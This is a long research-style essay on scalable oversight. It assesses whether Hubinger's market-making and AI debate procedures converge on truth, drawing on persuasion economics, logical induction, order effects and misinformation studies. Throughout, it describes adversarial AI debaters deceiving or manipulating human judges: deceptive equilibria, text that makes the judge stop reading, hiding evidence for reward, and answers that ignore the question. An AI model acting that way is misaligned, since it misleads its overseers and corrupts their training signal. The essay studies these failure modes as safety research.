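Economists asked long before Hubinger whether competition brings out all the relevant evidence. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional wisdom that it does when rivals try to influence a decision-maker with information she can verify. They found that she may not need competition if she is sophisticated and knows both the relevant issues and what the parties want. For example, a buyer who knows that every car has a service history will assume the worst of a seller who doesn't show it, so a seller with a good history will show it.

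Milgrom and Roberts found that competition does not generally bring out all the relevant facts if the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. Two car dealers may compete hard for a customer while both avoid mentioning fuel costs. Competition can make up for the decision-maker's limitations if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because a fact that one party wants to hide is then useful to another. This is encouraging for Hubinger's procedure, which always rewards the next speaker for opposing the current verdict. But the reasoning applies only to parties who can withhold facts and cannot invent them.

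Gentzkow and Kamenica extended this model by letting the persuaders decide what to investigate as well as what to reveal. Their central observation is that one persuader can add to the information that reaches the decision-maker but cannot take away what the others supply. They proved that more competition can't make the outcome less informative. With two persuaders who want exactly opposite things, full revelation is the only equilibrium under a fairly mild condition on their payoffs. (They considered only equilibria in which nobody chooses at random.)

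They also found that a belief can survive as the outcome of an equilibrium only if no persuader would do better, on average, by supplying more information. Suppose an adversary is rewarded for the distance it moves the judge, her belief is at 0.75, and the adversary could carry out a conclusive test. There is a 0.75 chance that she would rise by 0.25 and a 0.25 chance that she would fall by 0.75, so the average movement is 0.375. Saying nothing earns 0, so the adversary would carry out the test. The same is true at any belief between 0 and 1, so the only beliefs that could survive are 0 and 1.

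This is the strongest possible result for the optimistic view, but it needs strong assumptions. It assumes that the persuaders can run any test at no cost and that the decision-maker sees the true results. Gentzkow and Kamenica also warned that competition may leave her worse off when it gives her different information that is neither more nor less complete.

*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) notes that competition increases disclosure in some settings and reduces it in others. According to *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*, the effect can depend on which activity is costly. If concealing or falsifying information is costly, each persuader tends to reveal more when the others do. If disclosing verifiable information is costly, each tends to reveal less when the others reveal more, and additional persuaders can leave the decision-maker worse off.

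Hubinger's procedure could run into a similar problem, because the adversary gets almost no reward for a correction that the predictor already expects. If finding that correction takes effort the adversary would rather spend elsewhere, the judge may never hear it, even though the predictor expects her to.

### What pays the traders

*Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (Chen, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) reports that forecasts from ordinary prediction markets have been at least as accurate as the alternatives in politics, business, disease surveillance and entertainment. But these markets pay out on an event, such as a candidate's victory. A trader who talks everyone into the wrong forecast and holds on to the shares loses money when officials count the votes. Hubinger's procedure instead pays out on the judge's final opinion.

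*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows what an outside source of truth contributes. The paper is about how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that no one has yet proved or refuted. It treats each probability as the price of a share worth $1 if the statement is true. The market also has a *deductive process*, a slowly growing list of proved statements, which could be a public database of machine-checked proofs. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible gains are unlimited but its possible losses are limited. The paper gives an algorithm that sets prices no trader with a reasonable amount of computing time can exploit, and calls any such sequence of prices a *logical inductor*.

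"Logical Induction" proves that the price of every statement converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, making at least 20 cents on each swing. Since no trader can exploit the market, the swings have to die out, whether or not the statement is true.

A separate argument connects the prices to the truth. Suppose the deductive process has listed a statement as proved, but its price has settled at 90 cents. A trader can buy a share every day and make ten cents on each, because the proof guarantees that it is worth a dollar. So the price of every provable statement must approach $1, and by the same reasoning the price of every refutable one must approach $0. If the axioms neither prove nor refute a statement, its price settles strictly between $0 and $1.

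The prices therefore depend on the axioms behind the proofs. If someone added a false axiom that didn't contradict the others, the market would converge just as reliably and give that axiom a probability of 1, so convergence alone gives traders no reason to prefer true statements.

Logical inductors also anticipate proofs not yet found, much as Hubinger's predictor is supposed to anticipate arguments. If a series of theorems is easy to write down but each one takes far longer to prove than the last, the market eventually gives each new theorem a high price long before its proof appears. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged that their guarantees concern the long run, with poor bounds on how long it takes, and that the algorithm itself is impractical.

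The proofs do not carry over directly to Hubinger's procedure. The trader who profits from price swings has to buy a share and wait for a better price, but a myopic adversary never waits. Only the judge can serve as the deductive process. The predictor would have a true target if her final answers were as reliable as proofs, but if they are less reliable, it also learns her errors.

Hubinger later asked how people discover truths that nobody yet knows, and described several ways. Experiments and practical attempts show which ideas work. Peer review rewards work that other experts approve of, and he put debate in this category because it too optimises for a judge's approval. He was sceptical of this approach, since whole fields have learned to manipulate their statistics to get interesting results. He thought many advances come from people who care about a problem, work on it for years and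 share what they find. Markets let people bet on their beliefs, and he considered them perhaps the most successful way of getting people to produce and reveal the truth, though researchers had explored them very little for AI.

Hubinger valued the ability of markets to reward a good idea before it is proven. An inventor can raise money for a new battery years before anyone sells one, if investors forecast that it will work. Market making is his version of this for AI. But he recognised that markets ultimately depend on outcomes, because investors eventually find out whether the battery works.

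A commenter who had spent a year working on markets for AI mathematics addressed this dependence in a reply. They described all the possible arguments on a subject as a network of claims, linked where they bear on each other. Agents earn rewards by uncovering claims and links and by signalling which ones they found useful. If the reward mechanism has no access at all to the real network, the agents can settle on an altered version of it, agree with one another throughout, and earn just as much.

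Suppose the adversaries all treat a certain watermark as a sign of forgery when it is really a sign of authenticity, and the curator has no independent knowledge of watermarks. Their arguments about all the maps can then be consistent with one another, and the predictor can forecast her verdicts perfectly. If we add a few maps whose origins the archives record, and score the predictor on those maps against the archives instead of against the curator, the mistake lowers the predictor's score, and an adversary that corrects it can earn a reward.

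The commenter expected that even a few testable claims would break such an arbitrary equilibrium, but had not yet tested this on artificial data. The expectation is reasonable when the testable claims share their errors with the untestable ones, as the maps do. Another commenter asked Hubinger how this would help with philosophy, where neither experiments nor markets seem to apply. On such questions, the predictor has nothing to forecast except the judge's opinion.

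## The case that a settled verdict shows only what persuades the judge

Critics of the argument in section 3 start by noting that the predictor in Hubinger's procedure learns only from the judge's opinion, even when someone could check the facts, as with bridges and maps. A verdict that no further argument changes is a fact about the judge and the arguments she heard, and inferring a fact about the bridge from it takes extra assumptions.

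The simplest counterexample is a judge who ignores everybody. If the councillor starts at 60% and believes nothing that any engineer tells her, her verdict is settled before the first one speaks. No adversary earns anything, and the predictor forecasts 0.60 perfectly. She would be a poor judge, but her verdict fully meets the definition of settled. Whether a settled verdict deserves trust must therefore depend on how the judge responds to arguments.

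A commenter called Ofer gave a more worrying example in the discussion under *AI safety via market making*. Suppose the first adversary finds a text that moves the judge as far as possible from the predictor's forecast and also makes her stop reading. If the price was 0.50 and the text leaves her at 0.98, the adversary earns 0.48, almost the most it can earn from that price. Later adversaries add their arguments to the record, but she never reads them, so the price stays at 0.98 and the run counts as converged. In another commenter's cruder version, the predictor tells the judge to run out of the room, she does, and the forecast stays stable. Ofer added that the problem seems to apply to debate in general.

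Hubinger's post lists the risk of "deceptive equilibria", in which false arguments convince the judge more than true ones do. In the discussion he allowed that some incorrect arguments might stay more convincing than any correct one, "even after the human is exposed to all possible counterarguments". This goes further than Ofer's example, because here the judge reads an adversary's refutation and still prefers the mistake. Hubinger hoped that cross-examination would help, but it exposes only deliberate lies.

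### What the argument for truth needs of the judge

Section 3 had a single premise about the judge, that she accepts a correction when she hears it. Spelled out, it contains four requirements:

- She reads every argument on the record.
- Her final verdict does not depend on the order in which she reads them.
- She recognises a sound refutation, and withdraws all the weight she gave to the argument it refutes.
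- She allows for the fact that each speaker chose an argument in order to move her.

A perfect Bayesian reasoner meets all of them. A real judge will fall short somewhere, so it matters how far each requirement can bend.

The judge can skip anything that would not have changed her verdict, and occasionally missing something important does little harm. If the curator in section 2 overlooked the note about the 1950s restorer in one run out of ten, she would say 0.33 in that run and 0.75 in the others, so the best forecast would be 0.71 instead of 0.75. The harm is much greater when an adversary can choose what she skips, as in Ofer's example.

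### The order of the arguments

Consider a judge who tires. She starts at 0.50. The first argument moves her by 0.25, and each later one moves her half as far as the one before, whatever its content. The two sides take turns. If the speaker for yes goes first, her verdict runs

0.50, 0.75, 0.625, 0.6875, 0.656, …

The changes add up to 0.25 × (1 − 1/2 + 1/4 − 1/8 + …) = 0.25 × 2/3 = 1/6, so she moves from 1/2 to 2/3. If the speaker for no goes first, every change has the opposite sign and she ends at 1/3.

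Both verdicts settle in the strict sense, since the sixth argument moves her by less than one percentage point and later ones move her even less. Both runs use the same question and supply of arguments. The calculation does not depend on whether the answer is actually yes.

The judge settles at 2/3 or 1/3 only because the sides take turns. Her tiredness alone sets how far each argument moves her, so an adversary rewarded for that distance earns as much for pushing her up as for pushing her down. A long run of speakers for yes would take her towards 1. For any number between 0 and 1, some sequence of ups and downs leads her to it, and the number's binary digits give that sequence, with each 1 an up and each 0 a down. A well-trained predictor doesn't help. If the sides take turns and either is equally likely to start, the price opens at 0.50, jumps to 2/3 or 1/3 after the first argument, and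 never moves again.

Real people do not halve their attention so neatly, but the order of evidence does affect them. The psychologists Hogarth and Einhorn (1992), in *Order Effects in Belief Updating*, proposed that people treat their current opinion as an anchor and adjust it for each new item. In their model an opposing item lowers confidence in proportion to how high it stands, and a supporting item raises it in proportion to the room left above. Take one item of each kind, each strong enough to cover half the available distance. A person at 0.50 who hears the supporting item first goes up to 0.75 and then down to 0.375. In the other order she goes down to 0.25 and then up to 0.625. Whichever item comes last has more influence. (If such items kept alternating, she would swing between 1/3 and 2/3 for ever.)

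In their experiments, people read short scenarios, such as one about a faulty stereo speaker, and revised their confidence in an explanation as each item arrived. When all the items pointed the same way, order made little difference. When the items conflicted, the later ones counted for more. The model also predicts that this bias can reverse when people answer only once, at the end. The first items should then count for more if the material is short and simple, and the last ones if it is complex. Hubinger's judge answers once, at the end, so which side the order favours would depend partly on how the adversary writes the arguments.

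Expertise does not remove the effect of order. Bergus, Chapman and colleagues (1998), in *Clinical Diagnosis and the Order of Information*, sent 315 family physicians a description of a woman who might have a urinary tract infection. Every physician got the same findings, but half read the history and physical examination before the laboratory results and half read them after. The first group's estimate of the probability of infection rose from 0.67 to 0.78 and then fell to 0.51. The second group's estimate started at about the same point, fell to 0.44 and then rose to 0.59. Trueblood and Busemeyer (2011) found that later evidence also counted for more when students judged mock criminal cases with a prosecution and a defence.

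An eight-point gap is much smaller than the tiring judge's 33-point gap, and it comes from two pieces of information that nobody had picked to mislead. The experiments do not show how large the gap becomes when a capable adversary chooses the order.

The requirement can be relaxed here too. The order of the arguments may affect the judge's opinion during the debate, and a small effect on her final opinion does little harm. A designer can measure that effect by giving the same arguments to different judges in different orders. If two groups end at 0.51 and 0.59 on the same evidence, at least one of them is 0.04 or more from whatever that evidence supports. For the tiring judge, the same test would reveal an error of at least 1/6. But a judge who passes the test may still be wrong, since every order could lead her to the same mistake.

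### Recognising a refutation

Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, gave people a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message reported that a closet had held oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one corrected this to say the closet had been empty. When asked about the fire afterwards, many people still mentioned the paint and gas, including people who remembered the correction. The correction worked better when it came with evidence of another cause, such as arson.

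Later meta-analyses of such studies differ on how much of the false belief survives correction. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) combined 52 samples totalling 6,878 people. After a correction, people who had heard the false claim still differed from people who never had by between 0.75 and 1.06 standard deviations, which is a large effect. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies totalling 6,527 people and found a correlation of −0.05, just enough to distinguish from zero. Both analyses found some remaining effect, and its size probably depends a great deal on how the experimenter words the correction.

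Even a modest lasting effect from an exposed lie damages the argument in section 3. Suppose the invented laboratory test from section 2 moves the curator from 0.80 to 0.33, and the curator recovers only four fifths of that drop, to 0.71, after someone exposes it. Once the predictor learns to expect this, the lie moves the price from 0.80 to 0.71 and earns 0.09 every time an adversary tells it, even though somebody always exposes it. The claim that misleading arguments stop earning a reward is then no longer true.

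The lasting effects of exposed lies also accumulate. Each exposed lie multiplies the curator's odds by 0.6, so five would take her from 0.80 to 0.24. Repeating the refutation could in principle recover four fifths of what is still missing, but that would earn the next adversary only 0.08, while a fresh lie in the same direction would earn 0.12, so a myopic adversary tells the fresh lie. Other adversaries may push her the opposite way with their own lies, and then her verdict depends on which side has the better supply of lies.

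Some of the evidence favours Hubinger's design. An adversary earns more by restoring the price completely, which gives it a reason to supply the alternative cause that Johnson and Seifert found useful. Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false claim, much as happens when the next adversary gets a saved copy of the liar to contradict itself. But corrections worked less well if the false claim had come from a credible source or if people had heard it several times, and an adversary can arrange for repetition.

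The scheme in *How to buy a truth from a liar* requires only some chance that the judge will change her mind on seeing all the evidence, which is much less than full recognition. That chance gives the liar a reason to speak, but it doesn't make the judge right. If the remaining evidence has a one-in-five chance of changing her mind, she will still end up with the wrong conclusion four times out of five, even if the liar does everything the scheme requires.

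Repetition could make the weaker condition sufficient if the judge's failures to understand were independent, but they rarely are. If they were, ten different refutations, each with a one-in-five chance of persuading her, would all fail about 11% of the time. But a judge who cannot follow one statistical argument will probably not follow the next nine.

### Allowing for how speakers choose

Of the ten tests in section 3, eight are right and two are wrong. If the well is clean, the two wrong tests report contamination, and an adversary could show the judge only those two. Each multiplies her odds of contamination by four, so if she takes them at face value, her probability of contamination rises from 0.50 to 0.94. A judge who allows for selection would ask how many tests there were and what the others found.

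*Cognition, Argumentation, and Informed Choice* (Hafer and Landa, 2018) presents formal models of a society with two kinds of listener. Some draw every inference that an argument permits. Others, like Conan Doyle's Dr. Watson, miss the indirect ones. In the well example, the indirect inference is that a speaker with stronger evidence would have used it.

Competition between adversaries can make up for a credulous judge. The next adversary in Hubinger's procedure would present the eight clean results, and then even she would become almost certain that the well is clean. But this works only if the record has room for them. If each side may present only two results, she hears two that report contamination and two that don't, and her probability that the well is clean returns to 0.50, as it would if the laboratories had split five against five. Her verdict has settled because neither side can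 show her anything more. To avoid this, she needs either the whole pool of evidence or a fair idea of its size, but she doesn't need to see through every speaker's motives.

### Why agreement adds little

Two results from economic theory explain why it may be a mistake to trust a verdict more when several judges agree on it. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people start from the same probabilities and update by Bayes' rule, and their current probabilities for some claim are *common knowledge* (each knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, and so on), the two numbers must be equal. In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed that if such people take turns stating their probabilities, and each revises after hearing the other, they agree after a finite number of rounds, provided there are only finitely many things that either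 could have learned. Neither proof assumes anything about whether the claim is true.

Suppose a water main is leaking under one of nine houses, all equally likely, and the claim is that the leak is under house 3 or 4. Ana can tell from her meter whether the leak is under houses 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Ben can tell from his map whether it is under houses 1–4, 5–8 or 9. Each knows what kind of information the other has. The leak is under house 3, so the claim is true.

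Ana knows the leak is under house 1, 2 or 3, and says 1/3. Ben learns only that it is not under 7–9, because Ana would also have said 1/3 if her meter had pointed to 4–6. He is left with houses 1–4 and says 1/2. This doesn't help Ana narrow down the location, so she says 1/3 again. Ben can now rule out house 4, because if Ana's meter had pointed to 4–6, his answer would have made her certain that the leak was there. He also says 1/3, so they agree. They would have had the same conversation word for word if the leak had been under house 1, which would have made the claim false.

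Ana and Ben at least ended with the probability that their combined information supports. People who exchange only opinions may not. Suppose a lamp is lit exactly when two switches are in the same position, and Ana can see one switch and Ben the other. Each puts the chance that the lamp is lit at 1/2. They agree at once and have no new opinions to exchange, although they would know the answer for certain if they told each other what they saw. The example of the footbridge's bolts and the foundry that made them had the same structure.

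Agreement between the predictor and the judge is even weaker evidence, because training aims to produce it. Agreement among several judges is stronger evidence if they have not talked to each other. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), groups of three to seven judges of the same or different kinds either deliberated or voted independently. If seven people are each right 58% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 67% of the time. If the same false argument persuades them all, even a unanimous vote will be no more accurate than any one of them.

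### Whether the judge answers the question

All of this assumes that the judge reports what she believes. The AI safety researcher Joe Collman argued in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* (2021) that she may not, even if every statement that persuades her is true.

In Collman's example the question is "What is 2 + 2?" Alice answers "4". Bob describes something the judge could do immediately to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, and argues convincingly that rewarding his answer would be best for the world. The judge knows that the sum is 4, but she cares about consequences, and her ruling also trains the system, so rewarding Bob will get her more information of that kind. The winning answer is therefore whichever text within the length limit does the most good by her values, and this will rarely have anything to do with the question. Collman expected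 debaters to change gradually, first clarifying questions, then extending them and finally ignoring them.

He was more than 99% confident that this is a problem for the best possible play before human judges who care about consequences. He was less sure about practice, where he was 70% confident that he had not missed an easy fix and that developers could not safely ignore the problem.

Collman considered several fixes. Developers could hide the debaters' answers whenever a person is judging, so that the answers do no good in the world, but the judge would still send a training signal. They could look for a judge who follows rules whatever the consequences, whom Collman called "Kant 2.0", but a good enough debater might talk the judge out of the rules, and developers might not want the system to learn that judge's values. They could also add an agent to argue for following the rules. Collman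 thought this unreliable because, if a persuasive argument for the rules existed, the debaters would already have allowed for it.

One commenter objected that a judge can pick "4" as the correct answer and still use Bob's information. In the commenter's view, a rational judge will see when rewarding Bob is a bad idea, and if she doesn't, the problem is ordinary manipulation. Collman agreed that the problem arises only where manipulation is possible, but argued that it always is. He added that a well-meaning judge would sometimes be right to reward an answer that ignored the question, so developers could not treat such a ruling as a sign that something had gone wrong. In reply to another commenter, he imagined asking when to have lunch while the building is on fire. He said that hardly anyone would reward the answer "One o'clock would be best", and that he would not want the values of a person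 who did to have much influence.

Others expected something worse, that debaters would attack the judge's mind the way a hacker attacks a program. Collman thought this much less likely if the judge reads only about a thousand characters from each debater at a time. His own argument was about what happens when debate works.

Collman's argument also applies to market making, where Hubinger's judge writes her answer only to train the predictor. Collman thought that restricting answers to yes and no, or to a fixed list, would remove the problem in practice, but would also stop the system from pointing out that a question rests on a mistake. The yes-or-no version of market making is therefore largely safe from his argument. The open-ended version is more exposed than debate, because the adversary is rewarded most for answers the predictor thought least likely, and an answer to some other question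 is about as unlikely as an answer can be.

### How an honest judge should rule

A judge who does mean to answer the question still needs a rule for deciding between debaters. In *How should AI debate be judged?*, Abram Demski (2020) found fault with each rule he tried. The natural rule is to favour whichever side seems more likely to be right. But early in training both sides argue badly, and catching one in a lie tells the judge little about which answer is true, so the debater who caught it gets little reward. Late in training, the debater who answers first has usually taken the best answer, and the judge knows this and discounts the other's attacks as probable lies.

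He also considered the rule of school debating, under which a statement stands unless someone refutes it. This rewards whoever speaks last. Under another rule, the first debater to say something the judge can recognise as false loses. Demski illustrated this rule with a mock debate. One debater says that the sum of a list of numbers is 92. The other says 91 and gives the sums of the two halves. The first calls that a lie and refuses to explain, because the opponent could attack any further statement.

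Paul Christiano replied with the rules OpenAI had used at the end of 2019. When the debaters disagree about a smaller claim, they spend the remaining time on it, and the judge rules only on that claim. If nobody challenges a statement, she assumes that the debater who made it could have defended it in the time left. A debater who refuses to give reasons loses to one who gives them. Christiano acknowledged that nobody yet knew how much a judge can infer from learning that a claim could survive a debate of a given length.

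Another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, defended the natural rule. She proposed supplementing the weak early signal with other training data, such as debates between people, and assigning one debater to yes and the other to no. Demski said that this greatly reduced his worries. But one debater must then defend a false answer, so we can no longer hope that both will settle into telling the truth. The question becomes whether someone will usually expose false claims convincingly if the debate goes on long enough.

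Hubinger's procedure avoids part of the difficulty because an adversary that exposes a lie is rewarded for the full distance the lie had moved the price. But the procedure doesn't address distrust. If a judge believes only what she can check herself, her verdict on a question too large to check will settle near her initial opinion.

Demski went on to ask how much better at recognising truth a judge has to be. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (December 2020) assumes that every bad argument has a *defeater*, an explanation of why it is bad, and that every bad defeater has one too. After each turn the judge scores the new statement as though nobody could answer it. An apparently decisive defeater earns 1 point and takes 2 from the opponent, and a debater may concede for 0 points. The penalty has to be larger than the prize because, if both were 1, a beaten debater would always try another bad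 argument in case the debate ended before anyone answered it.

Suppose your opponent has just lied. By Demski's rough calculation, you should expose the lie only if the judge is more than twice as likely to accept your refutation as to accept a dishonest reply to it. If those chances are 70% and 30%, you gain 0.1 of a point on average by exposing the lie. If they are 70% and 40%, you lose 0.1, so you concede and the lie goes unchallenged. A judge who is only better than chance at telling truth from lies may therefore not give you enough reason to expose a lie.

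Demski saw that good arguments might have "pseudo-defeaters", which are wrong but convince the judge at first. In that case honesty is one equilibrium among several, and training might find another. After an exchange with the researcher Rohin Shah, he conceded that if a dishonest debater can always come up with another convincing reply, the judge cannot tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one. Shah thought one had to assume that such replies eventually run out. Demski preferred to assume only that they are harder to find than honest ones during training. Both are assumptions about which arguments persuade people, and reasoning about the rules of the game cannot establish them.

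### The systematic errors of human judges

Buhl and colleagues divide the judge's errors into random ones, which they expect to cancel out over the course of training, and systematic ones, such as those caused by claims that play on people's biases or emotions. They worry only about the systematic errors. The division is useful, but random errors cancel out only if they fall equally on both sides. The curator overlooked the restorer's note at random, one time in ten, and still lowered the forecast every time, because what she missed was always the refutation.

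Two well-known biases could sway the judge. People give more weight to evidence that fits what they already think, and they tend to accept what a machine tells them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studies the problem in judges who referee arguments between copies of a capable but untrusted model, and notes that researchers on scalable oversight had rarely investigated such biases.

The experiments with human judges suggest that prior beliefs reduce the benefit of debate but don't eliminate it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Debate improved their accuracy by 4–10% over *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. The gain was largest for judges with mainstream beliefs, up to 15.2% on the COVID-19 claims. Sceptical judges, who began by misjudging the claims and so had the most to correct, gained only 4.7%.

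In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.61% afterwards, so more than two in five of their verdicts were still wrong. If debate had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Their accuracy on related subtopics also rose, but that increase could be due to chance. Judges who felt very confident after the debate were right more often, and judges who had started out unsure benefited most.

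*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives a reason not to assume that even these gains carry over to harder questions. Most of the encouraging results on debate come from experiments in which the debaters can see reference material that the judge can't. There, debate can help just by bringing out facts, as rival car dealers do for a customer. Bringing out facts is easier than helping a judge tell the truth from a sophisticated lie when she can't reason through either, or helping her follow a debate that has grown too long for her.

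Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of their safety case. They suggest giving judges better tools, finding the right number and kind of judges, and letting debaters block types of claim that people are known to misjudge. Trial debates on questions with known answers, such as mathematics, could measure judges' errors, though a judge who does well on mathematics may do badly on questions where nobody can check her verdict.

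Better debate rules can only partly replace such knowledge. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a new debate protocol and proves that it is *instance optimal*, meaning roughly that no other protocol could do substantially better on any particular problem. The one exception is that a designer who can assume more about the structure of the human judgments may be able to improve on the protocol.

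## The case that the verdict need not settle

The tiring judge in section 4 settles because each argument moves her less than the one before. A judge who gives the latest argument half the weight, as in the example from Hogarth and Einhorn's model, may never settle. Each argument takes her halfway to 1 or halfway to 0, so if the sides take turns and yes goes first, her opinion runs

0.50, 0.75, 0.375, 0.688, 0.344, 0.672, 0.336, …

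The judge ends up alternating between 1/3 and 2/3 forever, because 2/3 is halfway from 1/3 to 1, and 1/3 is halfway from 2/3 to 0. If the price simply follows her current opinion, the adversary earns 1/3 at every step for as long as the debate continues. It has no reason to break the pattern, because when she is at 2/3, an argument for no moves her by 1/3, while another argument for yes would move her by only 1/6.

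Giving the latest argument less weight shrinks the judge's swing but doesn't end it. If that weight is w, her verdict moves between (1 − w)/(2 − w) and 1/(2 − w), a distance of w/(2 − w). With w = 1 she sides completely with whoever spoke last. With w = 0.1 her verdict moves between 0.47 and 0.53, and the swing is less than one percentage point only when w is below about 0.02. A judge who keeps swinging may still be worth consulting. If arguments for the true answer get a weight of 0.6 and arguments for the false one 0.3, her verdict swings between 0.58 and 0.83, so she always leans the right way.

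Hubinger's predictor, however, forecasts the judge's final opinion, and a good forecast would allow for the swings. Suppose she now stands at 0.50 and the one remaining argument will move her to 0.75 or 0.25. If the predictor has learned to expect an argument for yes, it predicts 0.75, and the adversary earns 0.5 by arguing for no. After enough of those arguments, the predictor gives 0.25 instead, and the adversary earns 0.5 by arguing for yes. This cycle stops only if the adversary picks its side at random and the predictor gives 0.50, in which case the last argument earns the adversary 0.25 for either side. If the adversary picks at random throughout a long run, the forecast stays near 0.50 until the last few arguments, and the finished predictor gives 0.50 for every question. That forecast misleads nobody, but it is useless, and the verdict depends on the adversary's random choices.

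In the discussion under *AI safety via market making*, Rohin Shah worried that the procedure might have no stable end state for a similar reason. Whenever the predictor learns to forecast the verdict well, the adversary may gain by switching to arguments that make the forecast wrong. This requires only that, for every answer, including the true one, the adversary could say something that would make the judge give a different answer. Shah thought this likely. He added that if the end state has to be a mixture of strategies, the predictor will give the true answer only some of the time.

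### Shah's coins

Shah's objection also applies to a judge who reasons sensibly, unlike the one in the last example, who arguably overreacts. The adversary would never earn anything if the predictor always reported the truth and every run confirmed it, but it would earn something by keeping the predictor uncertain.

In his example, someone has flipped many coins and the question is how many landed heads. The judge can look at only one coin at a time, while the predictor and the adversary can see them all. She assumes that half the coins she hasn't seen are heads, so she answers with the number of heads she has seen plus half the number of unseen coins. This is the right estimate if whoever shows her the coins picks them at random.

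Suppose a judge is estimating how many of 1,000 coins are heads, and the record has room for ten arguments, each showing her one coin. She counts every unseen coin as half a head, so she starts at 500. Each head she sees raises her answer by 0.5, and each tail lowers it by 0.5. The predictor's forecast of her final answer moves almost as much, because the predictor knows how each coin landed but not which ones the adversary will show. If half the coins are heads and the adversary picks at random, the first coin moves the forecast by 0.495, and this approaches 0.5 as the number of coins grows. The adversary's reward is the distance the forecast moves, so it earns about 0.5 with each coin. It would earn nothing if the predictor could state the final answer from the start.

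The forecast can also be far from the truth. Suppose the coins were biased and 600 landed heads. After ten coins, the judge's answer must lie between 495 and 505, so the predictor learns to output about 500, even though it can detect that the true number is 600. Hubinger replied that the adversary could quote the predictor's own answers. Shah agreed that this would help if the judge trusted those answers and relying on them didn't spoil the training.

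He was less sure what would happen if the record had room for every coin, but he suspected that training would still not reach the truth. Take 100 coins, of which 60 are heads, and a record of 100 arguments. If the adversary always shows a new coin, the judge will end at 60. The predictor learns to open at 60, and the adversary earns nothing. Suppose instead that the adversary shows a random new coin on half of its turns and says nothing useful on the others. By the end the judge has seen about 50 coins, 30 of them heads, and answers 30 + 25 = 55. The predictor learns to open at 55. On the first turn, showing a coin moves the forecast up or down by 0.25, and saying nothing useful lowers it by 0.05, so the adversary earns 0.15 on average, more than it earns by always showing a new coin.

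### What the adversary takes as given

Hubinger called this strategy highly non-myopic and agreed that the procedure breaks if the adversary adopts it. Shah didn't see why it was non-myopic, since the adversary earns more on the current turn without having to consider later ones.

Shah and Hubinger were making different comparisons. Shah compared two complete situations, one in which the adversary always shows a coin and one in which it does so half the time, with a predictor that has already learned the adversary's habits in each. Hubinger wanted an adversary that compares two arguments while holding the predictor fixed. When the predictor's opening forecast is 55, showing a coin earns 0.25 and saying nothing earns 0.05, so this adversary shows a coin every time. The predictor learns this, its opening forecast rises, and the strategy of hiding half the evidence disappears.

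Hubinger explained the difference with two theories of rational choice. An agent following *causal decision theory* considers only what its action will cause, while one following *evidential decision theory* also considers what its action would be evidence of. An adversary might reason that if it is the sort of model that often keeps quiet, the predictor must have learned to expect that. Hubinger counted this reasoning as non-myopic even if the adversary cares only about a single turn's reward. He thought such an adversary could still deceive its developers, but a strictly causal, myopic one could not.

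His reply almost succeeds in the coin example. Suppose the predictor has come to expect a coin on every turn and opens with a forecast of 60. Showing a coin leaves the forecast at 60, so the adversary gets no reward. Wasting one of its 100 turns means one coin will stay hidden, so the forecast drops to 59.9 and the adversary gets 0.1. Even a strictly myopic adversary will therefore sometimes keep quiet. On the first turn, the two choices give equal rewards if the predictor expects a coin five times in six, which makes the opening forecast about 58. This particular incentive vanishes if the record has room for a few more arguments than there are coins, because a wasted turn then leaves no coin hidden. But showing a coin isn't rewarded either, so the adversary may gradually stop showing coins until enough are missing that showing them is rewarded again.

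Shah then asked how anyone would train the strictly myopic adversary. Hubinger suggested starting with a method such as *policy gradient*, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high reward. This gives the adversary no incentive to become non-myopic, but Hubinger acknowledged that it doesn't guarantee a myopic one, and he relied on the oversight checks described in section 2 for the rest. Shah replied that he expected this part to break. As a test, he asked whether training on the coin example would end with a predictor that reports the true number, given unlimited data, unlimited model capacity and thorough exploration. He guessed that it would not.

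Shah said part of the difficulty is that the adversary's training does not correspond to a well-posed problem. An agent in an ordinary sequential decision problem takes later rewards into account, but this adversary must ignore them. The training is not a normal two-player game either, because the adversary's arguments determine what it will face on its next turn, and its reward doesn't account for that. In the summary he drafted for his *Alignment Newsletter*, Shah wrote that he was not convinced training would reach the intended end state unless the judge guided it there very specifically, which he didn't think developers could usually assume.

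Shah said that he might write some simple code for the coin experiment, but nobody seems to have published any. Holmes, in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, a prize-winning project for a 2024 course on AI alignment, showed that language models with openly available weights can play the predictor and the adversary. The project left out the steps that train the models on their rewards, so it could not test what training produces. *From Competition to Coordination* describes Holmes's project as the main earlier implementation, and lists traders who care only about the present trade as an intended advantage of the market design. Shah would accept that the design calls for such traders, but he doubts whether training produces them, and the published work has not settled that question.

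### Whether debate does better

Shah thought that debate had stronger theoretical support here, because Irving and colleagues defined it as a zero-sum game between two players. Any such game with a finite number of moves has an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The players may have to choose their moves at random, but every equilibrium of a given game gives each player the same average result. Market making lacks this guarantee because the predictor's reward depends on the final verdict and the adversary's on the change in price, so one's gain is not always the other's loss.

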